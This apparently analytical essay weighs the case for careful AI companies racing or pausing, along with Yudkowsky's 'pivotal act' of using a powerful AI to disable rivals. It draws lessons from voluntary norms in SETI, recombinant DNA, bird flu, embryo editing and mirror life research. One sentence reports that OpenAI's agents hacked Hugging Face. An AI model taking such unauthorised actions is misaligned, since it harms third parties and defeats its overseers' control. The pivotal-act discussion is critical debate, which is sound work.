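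In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) makes the fullest recent case for staying at careful AI companies. He argues against the view that these companies must stop unilaterally and their employees must quit, whatever others do. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can pause together just before superintelligence and use their lead for alignment research, which aims to make AI do what people intend. They would then release their system shortly before less careful rivals caught up. He argues that if careful people leave now, this fallback will be weaker and a global pause may be no more likely.

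*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) is Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio's appeal to researchers he trained and others who learned from his work. Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and he doesn't condemn those who stay. But he rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others because only it would use AI morally. In his view, neither country and no company is ready to build such systems safely. He also says he once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved, which is a useful warning to anyone judging how careful their own company is.

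Bengio has an interest in the matter too. He is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore accepts part of the race argument, that careful people should try to build something better before it is too late, but he thinks they should do so where shareholders can't hurry them.

The argument for staying depends on careful companies being safer. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts that they are much safer. He writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. OpenAI's agents recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe.

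A careful entrant can also make the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same resources, they put a larger proportion into speed. Suppose a careless developer has a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, and a second group, with a 15 percent risk, enters the race and has an even chance of winning. The overall risk falls to 17.5 percent. But if competition makes both hurry, adding 2.5 percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk returns to 20 percent.

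Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Alexander's fallback amounts to the same thing as openly domineering plans to win the race, because in both a group justifies accelerating by claiming to be the good one. He cites Alexander's own earlier advice to prefer methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing fails this test because a reckless company can race just as well. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. This is a fair defence of his aims, but until one of those pauses begins, his careful company still has to keep ahead of the reckless ones.

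A group has options between racing and giving up for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop training more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others don't follow. In the two-rival example, such a pause helps by giving the rival evidence that the group is willing to hold back, though it reduces the company's lead. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Alexander that a global pause will probably fail and that we need a fallback. But he expects, though he isn't sure, that moderate versions of stopping and speaking out will help the fallback too.

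For an individual employee, the answer should depend on the job. Someone who makes models more capable adds to the race whatever their intentions, but someone who looks for dangers and is free to report them may do more good inside the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains that he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design its model's character, despite his own estimate of the danger.

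### Using AI to stop everyone else

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a careful group that wins the race to build powerful AI would have to perform a "pivotal act", which would prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Refusing to build such a system wouldn't solve the problem, he reasoned, because several other groups would be able to build one within a couple of years, and a single careless developer could cause the catastrophe. An AI too weak to be dangerous couldn't stop them, so the group would need one powerful enough for this one task and safe enough to trust with it. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he offered it only as a stand-in for a more realistic plan. He thought that nobody was close to being able to do this safely, and he now campaigns for governments to ban superintelligence by treaty.

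The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He argued that a company that intends to shut down its rivals by force gives everyone outside it reason to fear it and will struggle to keep its own staff's trust. He also argued that even if the world must stop dangerous AI projects, it doesn't follow that one company must do it alone. The company could show the danger to governments and the public, who could act with much more legitimacy.

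The two-rival example supports Critch's point about fear. Suppose the leader plans to disable the follower, so that the follower loses 100 instead of gaining 10. A group then has reason to race once it is 60 percent sure that its rival will, rather than 77 percent. The rival might also attack first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that countries in a simple one-off race end up sabotaging each other, and that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the competition worse.

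Yudkowsky could answer that governments may be too slow, which is a serious problem for Critch's alternative. But a pivotal act requires a group to trust a new and extremely powerful system with a task that can't be rehearsed. If the group is wrong about the system, it may cause a catastrophe while trying to prevent one.

### The conditions of necessity

Morality and law allow people to act without permission in some emergencies. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard. Almost everyone would forgive him but expect him to pay for the damage. States can make a similar plea. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The state must not seriously harm an essential interest of the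 international community, and it can't rely on the plea if it helped create the emergency.

**Imminence.** In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's decision to abandon a Danube dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. Hungary said the dams threatened its water supply and wildlife. The court accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain enough, but found that this one wasn't. A developer with good evidence that a rival would deploy a dangerous system next week might meet this condition. The argument that somebody will build it eventually doesn't, because it would justify acting at any time.

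A group's urgency can also come from a belief that whoever moves first will gain an advantage, rather than from anything a rival has done. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the American government in a scenario where AGI had arrived. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

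**Last resort.** Hungary also lost because it had other ways to deal with the danger. Developers have alternatives too, such as a conditional pause, an agreement among companies, or a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei as saying on 30 November that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause research first and try very hard to reach a deal with China. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This fits the idea of a last resort much better than Amodei's position does. Such talks may fail, as Bengio points out. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Even so, nobody can claim to be acting as a last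 resort without first trying the alternatives.

The rule that a group can't plead an emergency it helped create is also awkward for frontier developers, because each of them is part of the race that the others say they can't leave. A company that entered to make AI safer has a better excuse than one that entered for profit, but its models still put pressure on its rivals.

**Proportion.** The harm done must be clearly smaller than the harm avoided. The careful group in the example estimates that it would expose everyone to a 15 percent chance of catastrophe to avoid a 20 percent chance. This might be defensible if the rival were certain to act, but if the rival would have held back, the group would have created the whole risk itself. Courts are also reluctant to let anyone sacrifice innocent people. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin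 boy to stay alive, and the judge, Lord Coleridge, asked who should decide when such an act is necessary. The sailors had chosen the weakest person aboard and benefited from their own decision.

Smaller emergency measures pass this test easily. A developer that discovers its model can break into hospital computers doesn't need the world's consent to withdraw the model, warn the hospitals and help them repair their software.

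**Accountability afterwards.** In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to another man's dock during a storm. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that they were right to stay, but that the ship's owner had to pay for the damage to the dock. A developer that acts in an emergency should likewise publish its evidence, submit to an outside inquiry and compensate the people it harms. Because nobody could hold the developer to account after an extinction, some of this has to happen beforehand, for example through Tan's deposit and a written statement of what would count as an emergency. The pivotal act meets this condition least well, because a group that had just disabled all its rivals would probably be powerful enough to ignore any court.

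## Whether voluntary rules hold: astronomers

Often the only rules restraining a group that can act for everyone are those it has chosen to accept. Astronomers have had such a rule about replying to aliens since 1989. Nobody has had a chance to break it, because nobody has confirmed a signal. But astronomers have had to use other parts of the same protocol, and people have sent messages to the stars while colleagues urged them to wait. These cases give some idea of how well voluntary rules work.

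### The 1989 protocol and the missing procedure

Early searches for alien signals produced false alarms, often because of radar on Earth. The Christian Science Monitor's *Averting `E.T.' Fraud* describes the fear that somebody would grab attention with a premature claim. By 1981, John Billingham, who led NASA's search, was also asking whether we should answer a real signal and who would decide. He and Michael Michaud helped write the first protocol, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989). Under this protocol, an astronomer who seems to have found a signal should check it, let others check it, and then announce it openly and publish the data. Nobody should reply until "appropriate international consultations" have taken place. The declaration left the procedure for these consultations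 to "a separate agreement, declaration or arrangement".

Most of the field accepted these rules. *Policy Issues on Communication with ETI* (Michaud, 1998) reports that five other international bodies endorsed them, including the International Astronomical Union, and that all but one of the significant American search projects signed up. The promise was easy to make, since it only required astronomers to delay answering a signal that none of them had found.

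Michaud then led the work on the missing procedure. The resulting *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (International Academy of Astronautics, 1995) proposed consultations in the UN's committee on outer space, open to every interested state. The General Assembly would then consider deciding whether to send a message and what it should contain. The message would come from all humankind, the public would see it beforehand, and states would refuse to help anyone who ignored the procedure. The draft covered first messages as well as replies. The drafters' *A Decision Process for Examining the Possibility of Sending Communications* (International Academy of Astronautics, 1996) explained that both raised "essentially the same question".

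In September 1996 the academy sent its proposal to the 63 governments on the UN committee. A year later some had expressed interest, but none would put it on the agenda, apparently because each wanted another to go first. The decision therefore stayed with astronomers. The drafters had half expected this, since UN bodies had more pressing business and nobody had detected anything.

### The dispute over first messages

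Within ten years, many members of the academy's SETI group had come to oppose the draft. Seth Shostak, then the group's chair, described the disagreement in the International Academy of Astronautics' *IAA Study Group Status Report* of September 2006. Many members thought it "unenforceable and undesirable" to require consultation before every transmission, because they would have to discourage the rest of the world from doing something legal. After many months of informal polling, an annual meeting voted unanimously to limit the draft to replies. Shostak wrote that Michaud was unable to make the change "for personal reasons".

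The quarrel became public at a congress in Valencia that October. Six days after the congress ended, *Nature* published an editorial, *Ambassador for Earth* (2006), which Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* (2017) calls damning. Michaud dates his and Billingham's resignations to 2007, after differences that "proved unbridgeable", and Centauri Dreams (2007) puts Michaud's in September of that year, though Nautilus places both in Valencia. Brin, who also resigned from SETI committees, complains that the meetings seemed stage-managed, and the unanimous vote didn't reflect the views of the man who had led the drafting.

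The objection that nobody could enforce the rule applies equally to the rule about replies, which the group kept. An unenforceable rule can still influence people who want their colleagues' respect or need a telescope owner's permission. Brin argues that if the wider draft had survived, critics could have shown it to the officials responsible for the big dish at Evpatoria in Crimea, who would at least have asked the astronomer Alexander Zaitsev why he wouldn't consult anyone before using the dish.

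However, Zaitsev's team sent messages in 1999, 2001 and 2003, when the draft still covered them. This suggests that the text alone had little force, though it isn't a fair test of an adopted rule because the draft was only a proposal.

Cortellesi argues that because nobody can prevent unauthorised transmissions, any guidelines for METI must be reasonable enough for senders to follow willingly. This is sensible up to a point, but a rule that only required senders to use a standard message format would probably win wide acceptance without giving anyone else a say in whether they transmit.

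### From consent to consultation

In Prague in September 2010, the group unanimously replaced the 1989 protocol with a shorter one. According to the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*, signatories would not reply without first seeking the "guidance and consent" of a broadly representative body such as the United Nations. In 1989, astronomers had agreed only to wait for consultations.

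The International Academy of Astronautics declaration, in the version dated 1 June 2026, no longer mentions consent. It says astronomers should cooperate with consultations through the United Nations and "other broadly representative international bodies", and nobody should reply until the outcome is known. The academy's press release, International Academy of Astronautics (2026), says the decision "belongs to all of humanity", so the drafters presumably expect astronomers to accept a refusal. But the declaration doesn't say that a refusal would be binding, or what to do if consultations end in disagreement.

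The declaration also still lacks a procedure for consultations, which it leaves to "a separate agreement, declaration, or arrangement", almost exactly the 1989 wording. If astronomers confirmed a signal, they would know that they had to wait before replying, but not who would run the consultations or what would count as a result. In practice, the rule is a moratorium on replies with no agreed way to end it. The declaration still doesn't cover first messages, because a footnote keeps the group's earlier decision in force.

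### How the drafters consulted

According to Garrett and colleagues, a small task group set up in 2022 wrote the new version. In spring 2025 the group asked the academy's SETI committee to comment on a draft, and about 15 percent of the members replied. In August it invited comments from more than 350 people, including other SETI researchers, a network of early-career scientists, a research group on the consequences of detection, and about 25 experts in space law. It gave them three weeks and received 30 responses, from fewer than 9 percent of those invited. Of the 27 who rated the draft, over 70 percent gave it at least eight out of ten.

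The wording on replies caused the most difficulty. The draft of October 2024 was stricter than the 2010 rule, and the draft of August 2025 offered a milder alternative for discussion. The present wording appeared in September, and the committee voted between December 2025 and January 2026. *A new version of the SETI protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026) reports a "very high approval rate among voters" but gives no figures.

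According to the academy's press release, the process "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners", but that number evidently includes everyone who was invited and did not respond. The task group openly acknowledged the low response, and it changed the text after reading the comments. Nobody asked the general public, but that matters less here than it would for a decision to transmit, because astronomers who agree among themselves not to speak for humanity take nothing away from anyone else, though they may delay a reply that some people want.

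During the revision, the drafters considered whether organisations should formally sign the declaration. They decided against it because they wanted the whole field to treat the rules as a collective responsibility and good practice, not as a contract among signatories. There is also a good practical argument for their decision. Michael Garrett, who chairs the committee, told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that the discoverer will probably be someone looking for something else who notices an anomaly in the data. That person would never have signed, and could reasonably think that a contract among SETI specialists did not apply to them.

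But signatures also showed who had accepted the rules. In 1989 the academy agreed to circulate a list of the parties every year. Gertz could therefore complain in 2016 that no Chinese SETI scientists had pledged to follow the protocol, just as China was starting to use the world's largest single-dish radio telescope. Without signatories, it is harder to find out who accepts the rule, and someone who replies early would not be breaking a personal promise.

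### Signals that leaked

Astronomers have had practice with the rules on checking and announcing a discovery. In June 1997 a team at Green Bank in West Virginia spent most of a day on a promising signal. A *New York Times* reporter phoned to ask about it before they had traced it to SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun. A later candidate, BLC-1, seemed to come from Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, but turned out to be radio interference from Earth. Garrett points out that it reached *The Guardian* before it was published in *Nature*. He adds that news of the first detection of gravitational waves also leaked, so the problem isn't limited to the search for alien life.

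In another case the discoverers shared too little. Russian astronomers recorded a strong signal from the direction of the star HD 164595 in May 2015, but they didn't alert other observatories that could have looked for it. Most people in the field heard of it only in August 2016, after a colleague passed the team's presentation to the website Centauri Dreams. The signal, too, probably came from Earth. The 2010 protocol called for checks by more than one observatory or organisation, so a voluntary rule had failed even among people who search for signals professionally.

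These leaks did little harm, but they are a bad sign for the rule about replies. Anyone with a transmitter who knows where a signal came from can answer it. Gertz has suggested giving the coordinates only to a few approved astronomers, but he concedes that this would be difficult because many telescopes would have to help confirm the signal. The 2026 declaration also commits astronomers to publishing all their data once they have confirmed a discovery, which lets others check the claim but also gives the coordinates to anyone who wants to reply.

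Douglas Vakoch, the head of METI International, thinks nobody could prevent "a cacophony of responses from Earth", according to remarks quoted by NASA Watch. He uses this to defend sending messages to extraterrestrials, arguing that anyone who searches for signals already accepts that people will transmit. That doesn't follow, since a person can search for signals without approving of everything others might do after one is found. But he is probably right that someone on Earth would reply even if all the astronomers kept their promise.

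### Who has transmitted since Arecibo

These are the main messages that people have aimed at other stars since the Arecibo message of 1974:

| Message | Sent | Who decided | Who else had a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to Altair | 1983 | Two Japanese astronomers and a comics magazine | Children contributed messages |
| Cosmic Call | 1999 and 2003 | A Texas company, two scientists who wrote the core message, and Zaitsev | Ukraine's space agency, which briefly stopped it in 1999 |
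| Teen Age Message | 2001 | Zaitsev and colleagues | Russian teenagers helped choose the contents |
| Across the Universe | February 2008 | NASA | No wider consultation on record |
| A Message From Earth | October 2008 | The social network Bebo, a media company and Zaitsev | Bebo users voted on the contents |
| Sónar Calling GJ273b | October 2017 and May 2018 | A music festival, a Catalan space institute and METI International | No wider consultation on record |

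None of these senders appears to have consulted an international body first. When they involved the public, they asked what to send, not whether to send it. The only outsider known to have stopped a message was the Ukrainian agency, which relented after hearing from Zaitsev. According to Centauri Dreams, its officials had also heard that American deep-space stations had refused to transmit Cosmic Call. If the stations did refuse, this was an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the project simply moved to a dish whose operators were willing to transmit.

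Half of these projects celebrated an anniversary: the magazine's 15th, NASA's 50th and the Sónar festival's 25th. A professional rule among people who search for signals is unlikely to reach the organisers of a music festival, who may not think they are deciding for the planet. Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos II* explains that the festival's organisers had the idea for Sónar Calling and asked the scientists for help.

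But the scientists knew that colleagues objected. Researchers and others, including Elon Musk, had called for a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sent a message. They released their statement in February 2015, just before a debate on METI at a scientific conference in California. According to The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter?*, Vakoch told reporters there that astronomers might use Arecibo to signal stars within about 80 light-years. Shostak dismissed consultation because he didn't know "what the decision metric is".

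No such worldwide discussion followed, and neither did the Arecibo transmissions. But Vakoch's new organisation, METI International, helped to send Sónar Calling from an antenna in Norway on 16, 17 and 18 October 2017. Scientific American's *Interstellar Message Beamed to Nearby Exoplanet* reported the transmission on 16 November, the day the public learned of it. The organisers then invited people to take part in the next transmission, according to GeekWire. Dan Werthimer, a SETI researcher at Berkeley, told *New Scientist* that 98 percent of astronomers and SETI researchers thought METI potentially dangerous and unwise. NASA Watch, which quotes him, gives no survey to support the figure, but even if it was roughly right, the small minority who disagreed could still send a message.

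Shostak's complaint deserves some sympathy, because a sender who was willing to cooperate would have had nobody to apply to.

### Those who held back

In 2015 Breakthrough Initiatives, a programme funded by the investor Yuri Milner, offered $1 million in prizes for designing a message and pledged not to transmit any until after a wide debate at high levels of science and politics. This is the best evidence that the norm has restrained anyone, because Milner could surely have paid for a transmission. The prize money alone was ten times the roughly $100,000 that Cosmic Call cost, and he had committed $100 million to a separate project that only listens.

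Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues designed another message, Beacon in the Galaxy, and didn't send it. *Controversy Surrounds Effort to Signal Extraterrestrial Civilization* (Cooper, 2022) reports Jiang's explanation that his team wanted to discuss the message openly and not transmit it in secret. This case is weaker evidence that the norm works, because the team also lacked a transmitter. They suggested using China's giant telescope or the SETI Institute's Allen Telescope Array, but engineers would first have to modify either one to transmit.

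It is hard to establish what people have sent since 2022. METI International planned to send music and a message about the climate crisis to TRAPPIST-1 that October, from the Goonhilly station in Cornwall. People have now sent messages to that star, so the plan probably went ahead, but a March 2026 copy of *List of interstellar radio messages* has no dated entry after May 2018. In May 2025 the European Space Agency also beamed Johann Strauss's "Blue Danube" from a dish in Spain towards the Voyager 1 spacecraft, to mark its own 50th anniversary and the composer's 200th. The waltz will continue past the spacecraft into interstellar space. Without a register of transmissions, nobody can say with confidence whether restraint has increased or people have only stopped recording what they send.

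### Norms, money and transmitters

Lack of money has delayed some senders, but it can't explain why there have been so few messages. A private company funded Cosmic Call partly through small donations, and a festival organised Sónar Calling. In 2016 Gertz described METI International as waiting for both funds and a transmitter operator willing to help, and the group transmitted within a year or so. Money matters more for a beacon that runs for years. Lone Signal, which began sending short messages from the public in 2013, hoped to transmit continuously from a dish in California, but its website has since gone offline.

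The main limit on sending messages has been access to a powerful transmitter. Michaud observed in the 1990s that few people had it. *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019) credits Zaitsev with guiding all the messages from Evpatoria, so one astronomer and one dish account for three of the six projects in the table, or two without A Message From Earth, which others initiated. Russia seized Crimea, where the dish stands, in 2014, and Western astronomers are unlikely to be able to use it. Arecibo collapsed in 2020, and Zaitsev died the following year. A reader commenting on a post by Gilster (2017) had already described METI as "effectively curtailed" by the shortage of transmitters.

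Norms have worked best when the people who controlled the equipment shared them. Brin notes that the SETI Institute's agreements with its donors rule out transmitting, so an enthusiast on its staff couldn't decide alone to transmit with its telescopes. The Ukrainian agency had the same power over Evpatoria but no settled view, and one visit from Zaitsev changed its mind. This suggests that a voluntary rule for AI will be stronger if both the developers who train the models and the companies that own the chips and data centres accept it.

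The messages sent so far were also only a mild test of voluntary rules, because most were too weak to achieve much. Nautilus cites Billingham's estimate that aliens with a square kilometre of antennas could read the 1999 message only within 19 light-years. On the same assumptions, they couldn't have read any of the Evpatoria messages on arrival, since the nearest target was about 20 light-years away. Colleagues and officials might have tried harder to stop a message that was likely to be read.

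The shortage of transmitters may not last. The astrobiologist David Grinspoon, quoted by Centauri Dreams in 2007, thought only a few mavericks like Zaitsev could then reveal our presence on their own, but one day there might be "one in every neighborhood". This hasn't happened yet, and the loss of two large dishes has made transmitters scarcer. But Brin expected laser-like transmitters to be privately owned within a decade or two. An owner wouldn't have to persuade an observatory, a space agency or a donor, and might never have heard of the protocol.

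## Whether voluntary rules hold: biologists and climate engineers

Astronomers' rules have hardly had to stop anything dangerous, because most messages to the stars were too weak to have any effect. Biologists and climate engineers have faced harder tests. Since the 1970s people have asked them not to splice certain kinds of DNA, make bird flu more contagious, edit human embryos, build mirror-image bacteria, or alter the sea or sky to cool the planet. Four questions help explain why some held back and others didn't: who had agreed to each rule, who else could act, what they stood to lose by holding back, and whether anyone would have noticed a breach.

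### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a tumour virus when his colleague Robert Pollack warned him that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put the work aside. Others went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had made *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic.

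Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signatories of an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause would last until researchers had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. The signatories admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

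The 1974 pause had little precedent. Time's *Doomsday* compares it to an appeal in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. By contrast, the 1974 pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. But a biologist had little to gain by cheating, because the reward for such an experiment comes from publishing it, which would have revealed the breach.

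In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers to advise them and 16 journalists watching. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976. For each type of experiment, the guidelines specified the type of bacterium to use and the level of physical containment, which ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. Some experiments required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

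The guidelines had force because NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money. Some scientists still broke them. In 1977 a team in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH hadn't yet certified, and said they had destroyed the results when they realised the mistake. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients abroad without his university's approval, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. The agency has relied on the threat of withdrawing grants ever since. In August 2026 it proposed replacing the guidelines with rules for all biological hazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Compliance would remain a condition of its grants, according to NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026).

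Asilomar's critics object that the scientists chose a question that suited them. The organisers left biological weapons and genetically altering people off the agenda, and focused on whether an organism might escape and make someone ill. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that this turned a political problem into a technical one, which scientists could claim to solve themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. He said they were making public policy and "making it in private".

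The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, and Steven Dick's proposal to copy Asilomar for METI relies on dividing a problem in this way. But the omissions mattered, because at about the time of the pause the Soviet government was setting up a secret programme to make deadlier weapons with genetic engineering, which a promise among academics could not stop.

The public did get a say in one city, Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 its council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments while a board of local residents considered them. The board heard from both sides for months, then recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which the council made law in 1977. (The National Library of Medicine says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, which is true of Congress but not of Cambridge.) Consulting people outside the profession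 didn't lead to the ban that scientists had feared. Within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were small, and NIH relaxed its rules.

### Bird flu

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin then produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In December 2011 the American government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) recounts.

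On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their H5N1 research (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012, *Pause on avian flu transmission research*). They would not try to make the virus spread more easily among mammals, and according to UW–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they would also stop experiments with strains that already spread more easily. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board that had advised the government, welcomed the pause but told CIDRAP News that nobody could agree on and carry out an international plan in 60 days (*Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*).

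He was right, and the pause lasted just over a year. It seems to have held, partly because the signatories included the leaders of both teams and many of the people able to do similar work. But the signatories also decided when it would end. In October 2012 Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the research was essential to pandemic preparedness and that anyone with approval from their government and institution should resume. Official advisers in the Netherlands had judged an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment to be enough, while Canada's public health agency required the highest.

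Despite this disagreement, the researchers announced in January 2013, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, that the aims of the pause "have been met in some countries" and nearly met in others. They asked colleagues in countries that hadn't yet set conditions, including the United States, to keep waiting. That August, Fouchier, Kawaoka and others proposed similar experiments on another strain, H7N9. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it doesn't seem to have changed the researchers' minds about the work.

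The American government has changed its policy on risky virus research several times. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, it stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. It lifted this freeze in December 2017 and began to review such projects one at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes how a presidential order displaced broader rules the day before they were due to start on 6 May 2025, leaving universities that had prepared for them unsure what to do. Under the order, a replacement was due within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one.

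The replacement finally came on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal agencies to fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban. An independent body reviews the doubtful ones and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose scientists say the ban does not apply. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

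SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the policy's wording is too vague. A week after the policy came out, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged as possibly dangerous would stay paused until the agency had written its detailed requirements. The largest gap concerns privately funded research. An institution that takes federal funds must report dangerous work paid for by others, but one that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The policy's drafters acknowledge that closing this gap would take an act of Congress.

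### Edited embryos

Doctors can edit genes in a patient's body without affecting anyone else, but a child born from an edited embryo may pass the change on to every later generation. In December 2015 the US and Chinese scientific academies and Britain's Royal Society held a summit on gene editing in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the organising committee. In its closing statement, the committee allowed laboratory research but called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate. The committee didn't say who would decide when these conditions had been met.

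In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child was born later. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of infected fathers. His experiment met neither condition. He had published his own set of ethical principles in a journal that later retracted them, and Chinese investigators found that he had forged the experiment's ethical approval.

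Several scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing. Emails obtained by the Associated Press show that He told the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello about the pregnancy in April 2018. Mello objected to the experiment and asked not to be kept informed. Stanford later cleared three of its academics who had dealt with He, finding that they had taken no part in the research and had raised concerns with him. Some of those who objected thought he had official permission, and if he didn't, there was no obvious authority to report him to. In 2021 a committee advising the World Health Organization recommended a confidential way to report such experiments.

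In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two collaborators received lighter sentences. China then made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo. The scandal may have deterred others. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, apparently dropped the plan after Russia's health ministry called it premature.

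Evans, Devaraj and colleagues (2025) describe the line between editing a patient and editing a patient's descendants as a barrier that has held for 50 years. That overlooks He Jiankui, who crossed it even though the line was clear and everyone could see at once that he had. They are more persuasive about a later attempt to allow editing only for "serious" diseases. People agree that sickle cell disease is serious but disagree about deafness, so a clinic could move from one to the other in small steps without obviously breaking the rule.

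Companies are now openly exploring heritable editing. In 2025 professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on it, but investors also put about $30 million that year into Preventive, a San Francisco company that wants to find out whether embryo editing can be made safe. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive's backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and that the company had looked for a country where the procedure would be legal. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also wants to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. Preventive says it is doing only preliminary research and won't go further unless the method proves safe. Proof of safety would meet the first of the summit's conditions, but a company can't on its own establish the societal consensus that the summit also required.

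### Mirror life

Every known organism builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. Chemists can already make mirror images of many of these molecules, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of such mirror-image molecules. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that normally limit bacteria might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants worldwide, and antibiotics or resistant crops could protect only a fraction of them.

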